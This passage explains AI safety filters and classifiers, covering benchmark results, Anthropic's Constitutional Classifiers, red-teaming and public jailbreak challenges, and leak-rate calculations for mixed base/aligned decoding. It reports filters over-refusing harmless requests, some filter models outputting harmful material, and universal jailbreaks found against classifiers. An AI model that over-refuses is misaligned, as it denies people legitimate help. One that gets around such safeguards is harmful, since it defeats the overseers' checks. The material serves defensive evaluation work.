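A prompt filter reads the user's request before any model answers it. Its accuracy doesn't depend on which model writes the answer, but it can't catch an insult that a base model adds to a harmless story. An output filter reads the answer. It can wait until the answer is complete, when it has the most evidence, but then the user has to wait too. It can also score the unfinished text after every token and stop the answer when the score gets too high, though the user may have already read the beginning. Some newer filters read the prompt and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question.

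Most filters produce a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Suppose a filter catches 90 of 100 unsafe answers at one setting and wrongly blocks 1 of 100 harmless ones. A stricter setting might catch 97 unsafe answers but block 8 harmless ones. Catching more unsafe answers without blocking more harmless ones is hard because harmful and legitimate requests often share a topic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces an open prompt filter, makes this point about topics such as self-harm and cyber abuse, and argues that developers should define the legitimate uses of each topic as carefully as the harmful ones.

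Prompt filters can be much stricter than the models they protect. Howard and colleagues compared their refusal gate with two prompt classifiers, which flagged up to 77% of the JailbreakBench prompts that the model did not refuse. Half of the benchmark's prompts are harmless, so many of these flags were probably false alarms.

The same problem arises in commercial products. In June 2026, the question "What is protein?" triggered the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the filters too broad. US export controls then made Fable 5 unavailable for almost three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 redeployed* (2026). The controls came after someone found a way around the model's filters, and by the time the model returned,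 Anthropic had widened them to cover some plainly harmless requests, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*.

### How open filters score

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open filters on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public collections of harmful requests, adversarial prompts and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and 135 of those were harmful. The table gives results for five filters. The last two columns show the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that the filter classified correctly.

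| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

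Qwen3Guard was the best filter overall, but it caught only about a third of the new harmful prompts. Young suggests that some filters may have been trained on the public prompts, although he can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, because he wrote them to sound like professional questions. A legitimate user might ask some of them, so a filter that caught them all would probably also block a lot of ordinary work.

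Llama Guard 3 1B did best on the new prompts, but it also blocked more than a third of the harmless ones, so its score may partly reflect a tendency to block everything. Two other filters sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict, and some of those answers contained the harmful material they were supposed to block. This happened in 13.6% of one filter's responses and 11.1% of the other's.

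Young tested only prompts, and he didn't include Llama Guard 4. *RealGuard* (2026) compares newer filters on model answers, but it also introduces a competing filter, so it isn't an independent test. It reports F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of blocked answers that really were unsafe):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Filter | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest answers | WildGuardTest | Weighted average |
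|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 81.9 | 43.7 | 69.8 | 89.0 | 66.7 | 64.4 |
| WildGuard | 86.0 | 64.1 | 84.1 | 94.7 | 75.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 87.1 | 70.9 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 79.3 | 81.3 |

The ranking of the filters is fairly consistent, but each filter's score depends heavily on the dataset. Llama Guard 4 scores 89.0 on one and 43.7 on another. Two filters with an F1 of 80 can also let through different amounts of unsafe text. One with 80% precision and 80% recall misses a fifth of unsafe answers, while one that never blocks a harmless answer misses a third.

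### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

The best-tested filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They target a narrow set of dangers, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained them as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. Acquiring restricted chemicals is on the harmful side, for example, and explaining high-school chemistry is on the harmless side.
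2. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests of each kind, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Programs translated and reworded these examples and generated adversarial versions. The researchers also added a large collection of ordinary harmless queries.
4. They fine-tuned one language model to classify prompts and another to classify answers.

The answer classifier predicts at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. As training goes on, its prediction gradually becomes the highest score it has given so far:

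p_t = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the score after token *t*. The formula uses the maximum because the program ends the answer after one high score, and no later text can reverse that decision.

### What red-teaming found

Anthropic invited outside testers to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained one, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a real product.

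The developer Simon Willison criticized the test's goal because he thought a jailbreak that works on only some questions would still be a concerning gap. His objection matters for mixed decoding because a single unsafe answer could do harm. Nine of the reports got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions.

Sharma and colleagues then ran a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of defenses. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the aligned model. Adding the prompt filter cut this to 2%, and adding the answer filter as well cut it to 0.5%. The first two figures are low partly because testers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters. Still, safety training made little difference on these prompts, and most of the reduction came from the filters.

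A later version of the filters, which covered chemical weapons, was more practical. It cut the success rate of a large set of generated attacks from 86% for the aligned model alone to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running costs rose by 23.7%.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a public challenge in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a filtered model to answer eight questions. For five days, nobody got answers to all eight. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The task was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. The filters also stayed fixed all week, whereas a company could normally update them.

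### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate filters with one that evaluates the prompt and the answer together. To reduce the compute needed, they added a probe, a very small classifier that monitors the guarded model's internal activity while the model writes. The probe checks all traffic, and a larger classifier checks the roughly 5.5% that the probe flags. The system then combines the two scores.

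The table compares four versions. A high-risk break is an attack that produced answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk breaks | Testers' queries | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Compute cost relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
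| One filter for prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The compute savings are clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The improvement in safety is less certain. At the first system's rate of 13 breaks in 695,000 queries, testers would have found about 3.7 in 198,000. If breaks occur at random, testers would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none in a system no safer than the first. The refusal rate is about a third lower than in the first row of the table. Anthropic's figure of 87% lower compares it with the 0.38% from the earlier paper.

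Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found none in the two-filter version either, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the program later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute has also reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers and for OpenAI's prompt filter on GPT-5. Failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore good evidence that a system is hard to attack, but it doesn't show that none exists.

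### How much unsafe text gets past a filter

The amount that gets through depends on the generator as well as the filter:

P(unsafe answer gets through) = P(unsafe draft) × (1 − recall)

Suppose 10% of the drafts for a harmful prompt are unsafe and the filter catches 90% of those. Then 1% of samples are unsafe and get past the filter. By the repeated-sampling formula from the discussion of temperature, the probability that at least one of ten independent samples leaks this way is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If an adversarial prompt lowers the filter's recall from 90% to 60%, 4% of samples leak and the probability of at least one leak in ten samples rises to 33.5%.

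The next table adds a safer generator and a more permissive one. The last column gives the recall that would keep leaks to 1% of samples.

| Unsafe drafts | At least one leak in ten, 90% recall | At least one leak in ten, 60% recall | Recall needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | none |
| 10% | 9.6% | 33.5% | 90% |
| 40% | 33.5% | 82.5% | 97.5% |

The OLMo 3 base model is close to the last row, with 39.0% of its answers on SORRY-Bench unsafe. A filter with 90% recall would only reduce that rate to the Instruct version's rate with no filter. If the Instruct version also used that filter, the base model would need a filter with 99% recall to match it.

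The choice of generator matters less under a strong attack. Sharma and colleagues kept only attacks that worked on a model with no safety training. The aligned model blocked 14% of them, and the filters stopped about 95% of the rest, so 4.4% succeeded. If the filters stopped the same share of attacks against the model with no safety training, about 5.1% would succeed. Replacing an aligned model with a permissive one would make a much larger difference on plain requests, which the aligned model usually refuses.

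Treating the filter's errors as independent is a simplification, because a filter tends to make the same mistake on similar answers. Suppose its 90% recall means that it catches every unsafe draft for nine prompts out of ten and none for the tenth. On average, ten samples would then leak for 6.5% of prompts, instead of 9.6%. But the chance of a leak for the tenth prompt would be 65%, and a persistent attacker would look for such prompts. Mixed decoding may also make the samples less alike, which would give the filter a wider range of drafts to misjudge.

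The share of unsafe answers also depends on what the program does after a rejection. Suppose 90% of the drafts for some prompt are unsafe and the filter's recall is 90%. Out of 100 drafts, the filter passes the 10 safe ones and 9 unsafe ones. If the program keeps sampling until a draft passes, about 47% of the answers it delivers will be unsafe. If it refuses after the first rejection, only 9% of requests get an unsafe answer.

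### Whether filters recognise base-model text

None of these studies tested a filter on text from a pure base model or from mixed decoding. Filters usually learn from an assistant's answers to requests. Even the unrestricted model that wrote training data for Constitutional Classifiers had been trained to be helpful. A base model might put the same dangerous detail in a rambling forum post or a character's dialogue, or it might drift off the request.

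The closest evidence on how safety filters treat base-model text comes from garbled answers. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested several filters as judges on 500 answers, 100 of them garbled, and WildGuard labeled 71% of the garbled ones unsafe. If it treated rambling base-model text the same way, the main drawback would be lost variety, because it would reject odd but harmless drafts. But base models don't typically produce garbled text, and many write fluently. WildGuard also received the original harmful prompt, so its labels may have depended more on the prompt than on the answer. It could label a garbled answer to a harmless request quite differently.

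Filters could also miss harmful words in mixed text. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd token wouldn't trigger a false alarm, and they use a similar running average when the system is live. If one token gets a strongly harmful score of +6 and the other fifteen get −2, the average is −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of harm of only 18%. Averaging works well for a long set of harmful instructions, where the evidence builds up. In BACo, though, the base model might contribute only a word or two at a time, and a single slur or dangerous quantity might not raise the average enough to be flagged. This is an inference from the design, and the larger classifier might still catch the word if the probe passes the text on.

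A probe could nevertheless suit mixed decoding well. The aligned model already has to process every token to make its own predictions, so a probe could check the model's internal activity with almost no extra computation. The developer would need to test whether that activity indicates harm as clearly when another model wrote the words.

Researchers could test this directly by collecting answers to the same prompts from a base model, its aligned version and several mixtures. The prompts should include plain harmful requests, disguised ones and harmless ones such as requests for crime stories. People who don't know which system wrote each answer would label it as safe or unsafe. The researchers would then run several filters at fixed settings, with and without showing them the prompt, and compare recall and false alarms for each source. They would need about 200 unsafe answers from each source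 to reliably detect a fall in recall from 90% to 80%. They should also match the answers by topic, since base models may produce different kinds of unsafe text.

### The case for relying on a filter in open-ended writing

Most people who want varied stories or names aren't looking for anything dangerous. If mixing in a base model raised the share of harmful answers to 3%, from the roughly 1% that Howard and colleagues found at high temperature, and a filter caught 80% of those, then harmful answers that got past the filter would make up 0.6% of the total. Many of them would contain an insult or a crude scene rather than instructions for a weapon. That may be acceptable in a tool for novelists, though not in one for children.

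False alarms also do less harm in this setting. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of dark but harmless stories, someone who asks for ten such drafts loses half a draft on average and still has plenty to choose from, whereas a chatbot user who asks one question and is refused gets no answer.

However, this argument holds only if the filter targets the right kind of harm. Anthropic's low refusal rates are for filters that look for weapons information, which aren't designed to stop racist jokes. Open filters cover more topics, but they make more mistakes and don't check for invented facts or ignored instructions.

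### When one prompt defeats both layers

With a hostile user, the important figure is how often the filter fails on the prompts that have already defeated the model:

P(harm) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails | model fails)

If the model and the output filter each fail to stop 10% of adversarial prompts and their failures are unrelated, 1% of the prompts succeed. If the filter instead misses half of the prompts that get past the model, 5% succeed. Both are usually language models trained on similar text, so a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other.

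Filters can catch many of the attacks that get past the model. In Anthropic's test on generated attacks, they missed only about one in twenty of these. But those attacks were fixed in advance, whereas people in the public challenge could revise theirs until they worked. Young's results also suggest that some open filters would do much worse on unfamiliar prompts.

Mixed decoding could give the safety layers the same weaknesses if a developer used one aligned model as the base model's partner, the refusal gate and the judge of the finished answer. If that model failed to detect the harm in a disguised request, all three protections would fail. AlignBeam comes closest to this design, although its judge is a separate model. Its poor results on disguised requests don't show whether the judge failed too, because the judge may have detected the harm but had no safe draft to choose.

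Safety layers that use different evidence should fail on the same inputs less often. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

Another option is to ask the model whether the conversation it just took part in was harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) tested this with Claude Fable 5, which flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, 94% of the high-priority ones, and 1% of harmless conversations. A 1% false positive rate is too high for automatic blocking, since the best filters refuse only 0.05% of traffic, but it could work for choosing conversations to review. The comparison leaves out harmful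 conversations that both the model and the classifier missed, which matter most here. In a mixed system, the aligned model might also trust the base model's words too much, because they would appear in its own turn.

A company can also look for patterns across many requests. The automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers set off the filters many times before it succeeded, so a system that tracked repeated flags could have suspended the account early. That defense isn't available when someone runs the base model, the aligned model and the filter on their own computer, where they can switch the filter off.
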